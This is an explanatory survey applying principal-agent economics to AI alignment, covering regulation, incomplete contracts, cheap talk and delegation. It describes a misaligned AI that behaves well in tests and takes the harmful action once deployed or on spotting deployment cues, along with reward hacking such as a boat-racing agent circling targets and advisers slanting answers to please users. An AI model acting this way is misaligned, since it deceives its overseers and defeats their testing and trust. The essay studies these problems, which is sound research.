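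If the regulator values profit half as much as consumers' gains, the price for the high-cost firm falls from 6 to 5. If it values them equally, the price falls to 4, the firm's unit cost, and no output is lost. The regulator knows no more about the firm than before, but it no longer minds leaving a low-cost firm a rent of 12. So in this model, output is lost both because the regulator lacks information about the firm and because it wants to limit the firm's profit.

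Many regulators cannot pay subsidies or collect charges like these. Amador and Bagwell (2022), in *Regulating a monopolist with uncertain costs without transfers*, found conditions under which the best policy for such a regulator is a price cap. Sometimes the best cap is so low that the highest-cost firms cannot operate. In the example, a cap of 4 keeps both types in business, and both set their price at 4. Consumers gain 18, compared with an average of 20 when the regulator can use subsidies and charges.

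Baron and Myerson's regulator also has to know how likely each cost is. Guo and Shmaya (2025) drop this assumption and look for a policy that works fairly well whatever the firm's circumstances are.

### When the hidden fact is what the agent wants

An agent may also hide its goals. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) models a principal who must decide whether to deploy an AI system that may be misaligned, meaning here that its goals conflict with hers. She cannot pay it, punish it or limit what it does after deployment. She can offer it only deployment, which also serves a misaligned AI's goals, so it will not admit to them if she asks.

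A deployed AI takes either a good action or a bad one. The principal gains *G* from the good action and loses 1 from the bad one, and an aligned AI has the same payoffs. A misaligned AI gains *R* from the bad action and loses 1 from the good one. If the principal does not deploy the AI, both get zero. Before deciding whether to deploy it, she can run tests that simulate the task without real consequences.

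Tests are useless if the AI can recognise them, because aligned and misaligned AIs will both behave well until deployment, when the misaligned one will take the bad action. Chen and colleagues therefore let a principal who does not know the AI's goals make the tests look exactly like the real task. The principal also erases the AI's memory between rounds, giving it what game theorists call imperfect recall, so the AI does not know which round is real.

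Since every round looks the same to the AI, it has to choose the good action with the same probability *p* each time. Suppose the principal runs *N* tests and deploys the AI only if it takes the good action in all of them. A misaligned AI then expects a payoff of

*p*^*N* × [*R* − (*R* + 1)*p*].

The first factor is its chance of passing, and the second is its average payoff after deployment. If it never takes the good action, it never gets deployed. If it always does, it gets deployed but never does what it wants. Its best choice lies in between, at

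*p* = *N*/(*N* + 1) × *R*/(*R* + 1).

With *R* = 1 and a single test, a misaligned AI takes the good action, and so passes, a quarter of the time. With three tests it takes the good action 37.5 per cent of the time but passes all three only about 5 per cent of the time. With nine tests it takes the good action 45 per cent of the time but passes all nine less than 0.1 per cent of the time. More tests make it behave better in each one but give it more chances to fail. An aligned AI always passes. If *G* is also 1 and half of all such AIs are misaligned, the principal's average gain is zero if it deploys them untested and close to 0.5 if it tests them many times first.

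When a misaligned AI gains a lot from deployment, the principal may do better by disciplining it than by screening it out. Suppose *R* is 4. The AI then breaks even if it takes the good action 80 per cent of the time, so it would accept deployment if it had to do so slightly less often. With many tests, the principal can set the pass mark just below 80 per cent. An AI that behaves well less often than this will almost certainly fail, and one that behaves well much more often gives up payoff for no benefit, so a misaligned AI aims just above the mark. Because it cannot tell when the task is real, it behaves the same way after deployment. The principal gains about 0.6 from a misaligned AI and 1 from an aligned one, or 0.8 on average.

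The principal has to accept the bad action from a misaligned AI one time in five, which makes sense only if that action is not too harmful. Disciplining can beat perfect screening only if *R* is greater than 1/*G*. If the bad action does a hundred times as much harm as the good one does good, *R* must be more than 100.

As with the supplier, much depends on whether the principal can commit to her rules. If she cannot, she would deploy a misaligned AI that behaves well 80 per cent of the time even if it failed the tests, because it is still worth deploying. The AI can foresee this and has no reason to behave well, so the extra gain from disciplining disappears. Screening still works without commitment, because she wants to deploy an AI that has passed every test and reject one that has not.

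The principal could also let the AI keep its memory and draw the number of tests at random. If every number from 0 to 99 is equally likely, the first round is real one time in a hundred. A misaligned AI's best choice is to take the bad action immediately, so a test almost always catches it. But the plan requires the principal to deploy an untested AI one time in a hundred, knowing that a misaligned one will take the bad action. Chen and colleagues prove that if she cannot commit to a testing plan in advance, testing an AI with full memory does not help her.

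An AI might also pick up clues about which round is real. With enough tests, perfect screening is still possible if every clue the AI could see has at least some minimum chance of appearing in any test. It is possible even when the AI sometimes sees an unmistakable sign of deployment, as long as the sign is rare. With *R* = 4, screening fails if the AI sees such a sign in more than one deployment in five, because it is then worthwhile for the AI to behave well in every test and take the bad action only when it sees the sign.

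Other assumptions may be harder to meet. The principal must be able to judge every action in a test correctly and simulate the task convincingly, and Chen and colleagues expect both to be difficult for some of the most valuable work, such as long projects. They note that a misaligned AI may behave worse if it expects another AI with similar goals to be deployed when it fails. They also assume that an aligned AI never makes mistakes. An aligned AI that accidentally took the wrong action 1 per cent of the time would have only about a 37 per cent chance of passing a hundred tests in a row, so a principal who demanded a perfect record would reject most such AIs.

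## Conduct that cannot be verified and contracts that leave gaps

The landowner and the buyer would both have gained from knowing more about the agent they hired. But a principal, such as the car owner whose mechanic fitted a reconditioned alternator, may know exactly what the agent did and still be unable to prove it in court. A promised bonus for careful work is hard to enforce for the same reason. Whether or not the mechanic was careful, the owner saves money by denying it and the mechanic gains by insisting on it. A judge will hear the same two claims either way, so the bonus gives a mechanic who expects this no reason to take care.

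Contracts tend to leave out what a court cannot check, though the principal and agent may still keep their word on these matters because they hope to do business again. Contracts also have gaps because nobody foresaw a situation, or because describing every possibility would have cost too much.

### Who decides what the contract leaves out

A publisher orders a fixed number of copies from a printer, the book sells better than expected, and the contract does not mention a second print run. In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, Grossman and Hart (1986) use this case to argue that whoever owns the printing press decides what the contract leaves open. They call this power a residual right of control, and they treat owning something as having that right over it.

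Who owns the press matters even if the printer and publisher always agree to a second run when it is worth printing. A printer who owns the press can refuse, so he can demand a larger share of the gain. A publisher who expects this will invest less in the relationship beforehand.

In his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart (2017) gives the example of a power plant next to a coal mine. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the plant can install a boiler designed for this mine's coal. The boiler costs 30 and adds 40 to the value of clean coal. The contract does not mention ash, so the mine can threaten to deliver coal full of ash. If the plant expects that the two firms would then split the 40 equally, it does not install the boiler, because it would get back only 20 of the 30 it spent.

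If the plant buys the mine first, it keeps the whole 40 and gains 10 from the boiler. But the sale also makes the mine's former owner an employee who manages it for the plant. Suppose she has an idea that would save the mine 40 but take effort she values at 25. She would carry it out if she still owned the mine and kept the whole saving. As an employee she needs the plant's permission, and if the plant takes half the saving in return, the 20 left for her is less than the effort is worth. The sale then gains 10 from the boiler but loses the net 15 from the idea, so the firms do better apart. If the idea would save only 30, the sale loses just 5 and is worth making.

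Grossman and Hart assume that each manager sees what the other has invested and that buying a firm reveals nothing new about it, so only the court is uninformed in this example. If the court could verify the boiler, the mine could pay the plant 15 to install it, each side would gain 5, and neither would need to buy the other. Two parties with the same information can therefore lose value in much the same way as a principal with a better-informed agent.

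Hart and John Moore later extended the theory to many assets and workers. They concluded that assets that depend on each other should have one owner, and that irreplaceable people should own the assets they work with. If the mine could not run without its manager, the plant would gain little by buying it, because she could demand a huge raise before switching to clean coal. Economists distinguish the right to decide, which they call formal authority, from effective control, which they call real authority.

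Real contracts often use facts a court can check to determine who decides everything else. Hart cites a study by Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg of investors in start-up companies. These investors' contracts often tie voting and control rights to financial measures such as earnings. The investor takes full control if the company does badly, and the founder regains most of it if the company does very well.

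### Paying for the part that can be measured

Many jobs include some work that a court or an employer can measure and some that neither can. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied how pay for the measurable part affects the rest. One of their examples is a teacher who prepares pupils for a standardised test and also teaches them to solve problems creatively, which the test does not measure.

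Suppose she has 10 hours a week to divide between the two. Spending *x* hours on test practice gives her pupils a benefit of 10√*x*, and spending *y* hours on problem-solving gives them 10√*y*. On a fixed salary, she cares equally about both and spends 5 hours on each. Her pupils gain about 22.4 from each, or 44.7 in total.

Suppose the school adds a bonus for test results that makes her value test skills three times as much as problem-solving. She now maximises 3√*x* + √*y*, so she spends 9 hours on test practice and 1 on problem-solving. The benefit from test practice rises by a third, to 30, while the benefit from problem-solving falls to 10. The total benefit falls to 40, even though test results, which are all the school can see, have improved.

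A bonus might also make her work longer, but if she kept dividing her time nine to one, she would have to work more than 12.5 hours a week before her pupils were better off than under the fixed salary, even if the bonus cost the school nothing. Holmström and Milgrom used this kind of reasoning to explain why employers pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output and workers who respond strongly to incentives. An accurate measure of effort is worth using when there is a single task, as in Holmström's earlier model, but the employer may do better to ignore it when two tasks compete for the same hours. In the example, this depends on the teacher being willing to teach problem-solving without extra pay.

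Teachers can also respond to test-based incentives by cheating. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt looked for teachers in Chicago's public schools who had altered their pupils' answers, by searching for classes with unexpected jumps in test scores and suspicious patterns, such as many pupils giving the same run of answers. They estimated that serious cheating by teachers or administrators occurred in at least 4 to 5 per cent of elementary school classrooms each year, and that its frequency responded strongly to fairly small changes in incentives. Altering answers is worse than the shift of effort in the two-task model, because it raises scores without teaching pupils even the material on the test.

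Paying for one part of a job does not always damage the rest. The Indian teachers with attendance bonuses taught no less than others when their schools were open. Attendance and teaching compete much less than the two tasks in the example, since a teacher has to be at school to teach.

### A reward function as an incomplete contract

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that a reward function is an incomplete contract. It sets what an AI system gains from each action in each situation, but its designers can never cover every situation correctly. The paper's example is a boat-racing game in which OpenAI rewarded a system for scoring points. The system learned to circle a group of targets, collecting points, and never finished the race.

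Contracts and rewards have gaps for similar reasons. The people who write them cannot foresee everything and have to limit the time they spend on details. A reward also has to leave out goals that no known technique can teach a system to pursue, just as a contract has to leave out facts that a court cannot verify. As with the teacher, if designers can easily reward a self-driving car for speed but not for courtesy to other drivers, they may need to reward speed less than they could. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the argument to language models, for which a complete contract would have to give the right reward to every possible reply to every possible input.

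Human contracts are supported by implied terms and sanctions that reward functions lack. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room. Someone later puts a vase in its path, and the robot knocks it over because its reward depends only on boxes. A human mover whose contract also mentions only boxes would walk round the vase. Her contract has an implied term against breaking things, which a court might enforce by making her pay. Even without a court, she might lose her job or her reputation, or feel ashamed. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) likewise notes that the law handles vague instructions with rules about what authority an agent can reasonably infer, backed by penalties.

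Adding a rule about vases would not solve the problem, because the right action depends on the circumstances. If the boxes hold urgent medical supplies, the vase may not matter to anyone. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want AI systems that can predict what a community would condemn and count that condemnation against an action.

Language models are already good at predicting what parties to a contract agreed. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) took real contracts, hid a term the parties had negotiated, and asked members of the public, experienced lawyers and language models to predict it. Members of the public were right about half the time, twice the rate expected from chance. The lawyers were right 59 per cent of the time and the models 88 per cent. The models were nearly perfect when the hidden term was commercially normal, but right only about 60 per cent of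 the time when the parties had chosen something unusual.

Somebody had thought of the hidden terms and written them down, so the experiment did not directly test gaps that nobody foresaw. It also tested only prediction, and a system that can predict people would object to a broken vase may still break the vase if its reward gives that objection no weight. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), on AI agents that write software, warns that developers cannot count on agents to recover unwritten knowledge or apply it reliably.

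### What happens to whatever the reward omits

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines when omitting something from a reward does serious harm. In its model, the principal values several attributes of the world, but the reward includes only some of them. Limited resources force trade-offs between the attributes. The AI keeps changing the world to increase its reward, which is its only connection to what the principal wants, so its goals differ from hers from the start.

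One of their examples is a system that recommends content. The company values advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the total value is the sum of the four. Their squares can add up to at most 100. The reward includes only revenue and engagement, because the other two are harder to measure. The figures below use an invented starting point and assume that no attribute can fall below zero.

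| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Reward | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The reward works well at first because the company has enough diversity and well-being to give some up. After the midway point, the same reward does harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process converges, it drives every attribute the reward omits to its lowest possible level.

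The loss here is modest because diversity and well-being cannot fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the principal's utility can fall below any given level, whatever the starting point, if two conditions hold. First, any change to the world, taken far enough, must lead to a state that is impossible or undesirable. This is true, for example, if each attribute adds less and less value for the resources it uses. Second, at least one attribute omitted from the reward must be able to fall far enough to cause such a loss. The result also assumes that the reward never changes and that the AI pursues it without limit.

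Relaxing those assumptions gives two remedies. If the AI must leave the omitted attributes unchanged, any increase in a suitable reward is a real gain, but protecting attributes that nobody has listed is hard. The principal can also keep revising the reward to cover whatever matters most at the time. This works if the AI does not waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for her to keep up. In the example, she would reward revenue and engagement at first and switch the system off at the midway point.

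*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a fixed scoring model in place of human judges and optimised language models against an imperfect copy of it. As the language models moved further from their starting point, their scores from the fixed model showed a similar rise and fall.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the teacher's problem to AI. They assume that a system's behaviour depends partly on its evaluation and partly on what the designer wants. Suppose each counts for half, and the evaluation gives a measured quality twice its true weight. An equally important quality that goes unmeasured then gets a third of the measured quality's weight, as problem-solving did with the teacher. They prove that an evaluation that misses part of what matters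 always causes some loss, but not that the loss is large.

Wang and Huang also argue that the problem grows as systems gain tools, because evaluators have to check how the tools work together. Ten tools make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950. If spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the number of pairs, the share of pairs that evaluators can check shrinks towards zero. This assumes that a fixed share of pairs need their own check. Wang and Huang propose experiments to test their predictions but have not run them.

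Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much a designer would have to communicate to make a fixed reward safe. They study rewards that depend only on outcomes, and an extremely capable agent that knows its environment. Their lower bound is

bits needed ≥ (1/*p*) × [*v* log₂(*v*/*u*) + (1 − *v*) log₂((1 − *v*)/(1 − *u*))].

Here *v* is the lowest value the designer could accept, and *u* is slightly more than the average value an agent would produce by optimising an arbitrary reward. *p* is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any one outcome, averaged over the environments it might face.

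The size of the bound depends heavily on these numbers. With *v* = 0.5, *u* = 0.01 and *p* equal to one in a million, it is about 2.3 million bits, or 0.3 megabytes, which is easy to supply. Marklund and colleagues expect the true requirement to be prohibitive because describing even one safe outcome of a long software project might take terabytes, and the designer might need millions or billions of alternatives in case the first cannot be achieved. Their main theorem assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of another. They relax this assumption by grouping similar outcomes, but leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to future work.

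They also prove that a less capable agent can do better than no agent, even when its reward carries very little information. This fits the first half of the recommender example, where pursuing an incomplete reward was useful for a while.

The size of an error in a reward is a poor guide to the harm it does. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that gets a small reward for reaching a stage on the way to its goal. If the agent must wait a long time after reaching the goal before it can earn anything more, it can earn more on average by staying at that stage forever. By contrast, *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves that scoring mediocre outputs too low can speed up learning, because a system whose mediocre outputs are scored accurately may spend a long time producing little else.

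### Missing information or a faulty specification

One can see these failures as an information problem in which the principal is better informed, because she knows what she values and the AI does not. Marklund and colleagues measure in bits how much she has to tell the AI, and in their model she would lose nothing if she could communicate all of it. But she also lacks information, since a designer who had known about the vase could have mentioned it in the reward.

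Hadfield-Menell's dissertation, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes as a remedy an AI that treats the reward as evidence about a goal it cannot observe and remains uncertain what that goal is. The dissertation shows that this uncertainty gives the AI a reason to seek supervision.

The case for calling it a specification problem is that better information may not solve it. In the recommender example, the company could know exactly what it values and see well-being collapse, but it would still lose if it could not change the reward. Telling the AI about well-being would not help, because well-being does not affect the AI's reward. The plant and the mine also knew everything relevant about each other, but they lost value because they could not write an enforceable term about the boiler.

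Which view is right depends on how the AI uses what it learns about the principal. If it treats the reward as evidence of her goal, learning more about her can improve its choices. If it pursues the reward exactly as written, the same knowledge gives it no reason to serve her better, and she has to change the reward or limit what the AI can do.

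## Advice from an expert with interests of its own

Many agents, such as financial advisers, only tell the principal what they know and leave the decision to her, unlike mechanics, drillers and suppliers, who do work for her. She usually cannot make the adviser's pay depend on what he says. She also has not promised to act on his answer in a set way, unlike the buyer who offered her supplier a menu of deals. She listens and then does whatever looks best to her. Economists call such messages cheap talk if they cost nothing to send and the listener cannot check them.

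### Why a biased adviser has to be vague

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much information an expert can convey through cheap talk when his interests differ somewhat from the listener's. Suppose an investor asks an adviser what proportion of her savings to put into stocks. The right proportion for her, *s*, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and only the adviser knows it. He earns commission on stocks, so he wants her to invest a larger proportion, *s* + *b*. He does not want her to invest everything, because she would leave him if she lost too much. If she invests *a*, her loss is (*a* − *s*)² and his is (*a* − *s* − *b*)².

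Suppose *b* is 0.12 and she believes any number he gives her. When the right proportion, *s*, is 0.40, he says 0.52 and gets what he wants. If she catches on and subtracts 0.12 from his figure, he will say 0.64, and if she subtracts 0.24, he will say 0.76. His reports therefore cannot always reveal *s* exactly, because if they did, he would gain by talking as if *s* were 0.12 higher.

Vaguer advice can still be credible. Suppose he says only "low" when *s* is below 0.26 and "high" when it is above. She then invests the average for that range, which is 0.13 after "low" and 0.63 after "high". He can exaggerate only by saying "high" instead of "low", which raises her investment by 0.50, often far more than he wants. If *s* is 0.10, he would like her to invest 0.22. Saying "low" leaves her 0.09 short of that, while "high" takes her 0.41 past it, so he tells the truth. If *s* is exactly 0.26,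 he would like her to invest 0.38, which is 0.25 away from both 0.13 and 0.63, so either word suits him equally. He prefers "low" when *s* is smaller than that and "high" when it is larger.

The same reasoning gives the rule for any number of intervals. The investor always chooses the midpoint of the interval the adviser names. Take a cut with an interval of length *L* below it and one of length *L*′ above it. The two midpoints are *L*/2 below the cut and *L*′/2 above it, so the point halfway between them is (*L*′ − *L*)/4 above the cut. When *s* is at the cut, the adviser's ideal is *b* above it. For him to be indifferent, his ideal must be that halfway point, so

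*L*′ = *L* + 4*b*.

Each interval is therefore 4*b* longer than the one below it. If the first has length ℓ, then *N* intervals have a total length of *N*ℓ + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*, which must equal 1. Since ℓ has to be positive, *N* intervals are possible only if

2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1.

With *b* = 0.12, the left side is 0.48 for two intervals and 1.44 for three, so the adviser can use at most two. Their lengths are 0.26 and 0.74. A bias of 0.01 allows up to seven intervals. With a bias of 0.25 or more, the adviser cannot use even two, and the investor learns nothing.

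The receiver may learn nothing even when the sender's bias is small, because there is always a "babbling" equilibrium in which the sender talks at random and the receiver ignores him (Dean's lecture notes *Cheap Talk*, 2017). The words are only conventions, and Dean remarks that the sender could use the names of football teams.

Crawford and Sobel proved that equilibrium messages take this interval form under much more general assumptions. In a *Corrigendum*, Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected errors in the proof that such equilibria exist, and the theorem still holds. Under some further assumptions, both parties expect to do best in the equilibrium with the most intervals, and the closer their interests are, the better the receiver does in that equilibrium.

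In the example, the investor's average loss is about 0.083 with no advice and 0.035 with the two-word advice, which leaves the adviser with an average loss of about 0.050. If he could bind himself to report *s* exactly, her loss would fall to zero and his to 0.014. She would also lose only 0.014 if she let him choose the proportion himself. An information rent goes to the agent, but the losses here benefit neither of them. His bias hurts the adviser too, because the investor knows about it and discounts what he says.

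### When the expert can show proof

The investor's adviser can only make claims, without evidence to support them. The outcome is very different if an expert has evidence that he can hide but cannot forge. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces the study of this case to Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, who each published on it in 1981.

Suppose every seller of a used car has an inspection certificate with a score from 1 to 5, all equally likely, and a car is worth 1,000 to buyers for each point. If no seller showed the certificate, buyers would pay 3,000, the average value. Sellers with a 4 or a 5 can get more by showing theirs. Buyers then know that a seller who shows no certificate has a 3 at best, and they pay that seller only 2,000, so sellers with a 3 show theirs too. The price without a certificate then falls to 1,500, and sellers with a 2 do the same. Only sellers with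 a 1 have nothing to gain, so buyers who see no certificate assume the score is 1. Milgrom (1981) proved a similar result in *Good News and Bad News*, where buyers expect any product information that a salesman withholds to be unfavourable.

Economists call this process unraveling. It runs in the opposite direction to Akerlof's, in which the owners of the best cars left the market because they could not prove how good their cars were. Unlike in cheap talk, the size of the conflict of interest does not matter. Every seller here wants the highest price he can get, a far bigger conflict than the adviser's 0.12, yet the buyer ends up knowing everything the seller knows.

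Unraveling can stop early if showing the evidence costs something. If releasing a certificate costs 600, a seller with a 2 would get 2,000 − 600 = 1,400 by showing it and 1,500 by staying silent, so he stays silent.

It also stops when buyers can't be sure that a seller has any evidence. Suppose half the sellers never had their cars inspected and can't prove it. If sellers with a 1 or a 2 hide their certificates, a car without a certificate is worth about 2,570 on average. A seller with a 3 still does better by showing his certificate, while one with a 2 does better by hiding it. Sellers who were never inspected lose out, because their cars are worth 3,000 on average but sell for about 2,570.

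Finally, buyers have to treat silence as bad news. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this with a simple laboratory game. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld was strongly related to what they thought receivers would do, and their beliefs about receivers were accurate on average. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback, so senders gained by withholding bad news. A principal who knows that evidence exists can ask to see it instead of relying on her own suspicion.

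### Estate agents and taxi drivers

An estate agent knows the local market better than most owners and advises them whether to accept an offer. Suppose he keeps 1.5 per cent of the sale price. If two more weeks of viewings would raise the price by 10,000, the owner gains most of that, but the agent gains only 150, which may not be worth two weeks of his time. In that case, he does better by persuading the owner that the present offer is a good one. When he sells his own house, he gets the full benefit of waiting.

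Levitt and Syverson (2008), in *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed*, looked for bad advice by comparing houses that real estate agents sold for themselves with houses they sold for clients, adjusting for the features of each house in the data. The agents' own houses sold for 3.7 per cent more and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer. The gap was larger where agents had a bigger information advantage.

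The comparison depends on the data covering everything that makes a house valuable. Liu, Nowak and colleagues (2020), in *Asymmetric or Incomplete Information about Asset Values?*, added information from the written descriptions in the listings, and the premium on agents' own homes largely disappeared. Agents may own houses that are better in ways the usual data leave out. *Asymmetric Information and Personal Affiliations in Brokered Housing Transactions* still finds a premium, though a smaller one of about 1.6 per cent, or 3,200 dollars, for sellers with an estate agent's licence. Close relatives of licence holders get about the same. The premium is smaller where public property records are informative, and better houses alone would not obviously explain that. So information probably plays a part, but 3.7 per cent looks too high as an estimate of what bad advice costs a client.

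Taxi rides would be easier to compare than houses, because different passengers can ask for the same trip. Suppose a driver takes the direct route with a local but makes a detour with a visitor who does not know the city. With a foreigner who does not know the fares either, he makes a detour and also overcharges. He would gain from cheating any of them, so he must treat them differently because of what he thinks each one does not know.

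### Eight language models as advisers

*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models as the adviser in Crawford and Sobel's game. Each model saw the state (a number between 0 and 1), its own bias *b* and the payoff rules, then wrote one message to a receiver. The receiver was a statistical program, fitted to each model's messages, that estimated the state from each message. The study used 39,569 calls to the models, including follow-up tests.

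The table compares the models' messages with those in the equilibrium that has the most intervals. The measure of information is 0 if the message doesn't help in guessing the state and 1 if it shows which of 20 equal bands contains the state. The figures leave out Llama-3.3-70B because about 16 per cent of its answers broke the required format.

| Bias | Most intervals possible | Information in that equilibrium | Information in the models' messages |
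|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models revealed less as the bias grew, as the theory predicts, but they always revealed far more than the equilibrium allows. They typically stated the true number plus their bias, so with a bias of 0.12 and a true number of 0.40, they would state 0.52. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff, or stressing honesty instead, made almost no difference.

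This is hard to call honest, since 0.52 is false as a statement about the state. But a bare number is ambiguous, and the models may have meant it as the action they wanted. The messages held nearly all the information a user could want, but only a user who knew the bias could make full use of it. A receiver who knows the pattern can subtract 0.12 and lose nothing, as the program in the experiment did. A person who took the number at face value would do exactly what the biased adviser wanted.

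The models may instead have failed to work out the game. Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested this by telling the models how many intervals the best equilibrium has. The four reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, then stated a correct interval in 20 to 99 per cent of their messages, depending on the model and the bias. The other four models almost never stated a correct one.

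The researchers nearly missed this result because their original program for reading the messages treated "Interval 7" as the number 7, on the same scale as an endpoint such as 0.51. With a bias of 0.01, GPT-5.5 gave the boundaries of the seven intervals correctly in 80 per cent of its messages, but the program scored it as using only two intervals. The researchers corrected the program and checked the wording of the messages directly.

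To check whether the models were calculating or repeating a formula from their training data, the researchers specified a number of intervals that is impossible for the bias in question. Gemini 3.5 Flash ignored the instruction and stated an interval from the true equilibrium in 9 to 35 per cent of its messages. No other model did so in more than 2 per cent. GPT-5.5, which had done well with the correct number, mostly gave labels such as "Interval 9" that fitted the impossible number.

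Even a model that understood the game had no reason to be vague here, because the receiver had already learned to decode each model's messages. With a bias of 0.12, an adviser that revealed everything lost 0.014 on average, while one that used the two intervals lost 0.050. Hasani Balyani and colleagues do not conclude that the models are honest or that they are incapable of strategy, and they want to run a test in which vagueness would benefit the adviser. They also cite laboratory studies in which people, too, often revealed more than they would in the most informative equilibrium.

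### How far to trust an adviser who may be lying

A constant, known exaggeration is easy to correct. But someone who asks an AI system for advice often does not know whether its reports are biased, or in which direction. In *Robust Trust*, Dworczak and Smolin (2026) ask what a principal should do if she knows only the probability α that her adviser is truthful. With probability 1 − α, the adviser is misaligned and may report anything, whether because of its goals or some other fault. The principal wants the rule for acting on the advice that gives the best average result if a misaligned adviser does as much harm as it can.

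In one of their examples, a doctor decides whether to send a patient for further tests. An AI system reads the patient's x-ray and reports a probability that the patient is sick, and the doctor has formed her own view from an interview. Before the x-ray and the interview, the patient is equally likely to be sick or healthy. A needless test is as bad as a missed illness, so she orders the test if the probability of illness, based on both the AI's report and her own view, is at least one half.

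The best rule is to take the report at face value if it falls inside a certain interval, the trust region, and to replace it with the nearest end of the interval if it falls outside. If all values of the AI's true estimate are equally likely, and the same goes for the doctor's, the lower end of the trust region is

[√((1 − α)(1 + 2α)) − (1 − α)] / 2α

for any α above one half, and the upper end is 1 minus that. With α = 0.75, the region runs from about 0.36 to 0.64. It widens to between 0.24 and 0.76 at α = 0.9, and to between 0.08 and 0.92 at α = 0.99. If α is one half or less, the doctor should ignore the AI.

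Suppose α is 0.75, the AI reports 0.95 and the doctor's own estimate is 0.30. If she takes the report at face value, the two combine to give a probability of about 0.89, so she orders the test. If the report is cut to 0.64, they give 0.43 and she does not. With reports cut this way, she orders a test only if her own estimate is at least 0.36, however confident the AI is.

The limit of 0.64 depends on who would send a very high report. A truthful AI does so when its estimate is above 0.64, which happens 36 per cent of the time, and those estimates average 0.82. A misaligned AI does the most harm by sending high reports when the patient is probably healthy, which is half the time, and its true estimates then average 0.25. When α is 0.75, about 68 per cent of the high reports are truthful and 32 per cent are not. The average of 0.82 and 0.25 in those proportions is 0.64, so a doctor who expects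 the worst should treat any higher report as 0.64. This rule is also her best response to each report, so she does not have to commit to it in advance.

The doctor therefore gets exact information from moderate reports but not from extreme ones, whereas the investor got only coarse information across the whole scale. If a missed illness is worse than a needless test, the doctor's trust region moves up and she trusts high reports more. If the decision is yes or no and the principal has no information of her own, the best rule is usually to trust the adviser completely or not at all.

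When there are more than two possibilities, an adviser can be useful even if it is usually misaligned. Suppose a car has one of ten equally likely faults, and an adviser knows which one but tells the truth only 20 per cent of the time. If his answers were unrelated to the real fault, they would be right only 10 per cent of the time, so they must carry some information. In this example, advice can help whenever the adviser tells the truth more than 10 per cent of the time.

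The rule's weakness is that it depends on α, the probability that an AI system is truthful, which users usually do not know. Assuming the worst also wastes information when the fault is mild. If a doctor knew that the AI added 0.12 to every estimate, she could subtract it and use even the extreme reports.

### Who gets the most tilted advice

An adviser's bias may also depend on the person asking. In *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, Egorov and Sonin (2026) model an AI that knows more than the user about some fact. Its objective includes both accuracy and how well off the user feels, so it tilts its answers towards what the user would like to believe.

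Users who understand this can filter out the predictable part of the tilt. They still learn less than they could, because the AI's answers also depend less on the facts. Users who underestimate how much the AI slants its answers to please them treat its agreement as evidence, so their political preferences distort their factual beliefs, which leads to polarisation in the model.

Better-informed users get more informative and less slanted advice. Similarly, a taxi driver might make detours only with strangers to the city, though his motive is money. In both cases, the people who most need an expert get the worst service. Understanding the AI's motives does not fully solve the problem, because it helps users interpret the AI's answers but can also make those answers less informative.

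Egorov and Sonin find that the distortion matters most when a user's preferences and prior beliefs point in different directions, as when someone wants a policy to work but suspects that it does not. It matters less when an AI confirms what a user both believes and wants to believe, as in an echo chamber, though one might expect the most harm there.

These results come from a model, not from measurements of real systems, but Egorov and Sonin also propose a way to test real systems. Researchers usually cannot change the facts to see whether an AI's answers follow them. But they can vary what users say they want separately from what users say they believe, and infer from the answers how closely the AI follows the facts.

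## Whether to hand the decision to the better-informed party

The investor listened to her adviser and then chose for herself. She could instead let him choose what proportion of her savings to put into stocks, since he knows the right one. If she keeps the decision, she loses part of what he knows, because a biased adviser cannot credibly tell her all of it. If she lets him decide, the choice will reflect everything he knows but will also be skewed towards what he wants.

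### Deciding alone, asking or delegating

Dessein (2002) compared these losses in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*. In the investor's example, an adviser who can choose freely always invests *s* + *b*, the right proportion plus his bias, so she loses *b*² whatever *s* is. This assumes he can invest borrowed money when *s* + *b* exceeds 1. If she decides alone, she invests half her savings and loses 1/12, or about 0.083, on average.

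If the agent's bias is 0.12, the principal's expected loss is 0.12² = 0.0144 when she delegates and about 0.035 when she only takes his advice, so she should let him decide. If his bias is 0.3, she learns nothing from his advice. Her expected loss is then 0.09 if she delegates and 0.083 if she decides alone, so she should keep the decision.

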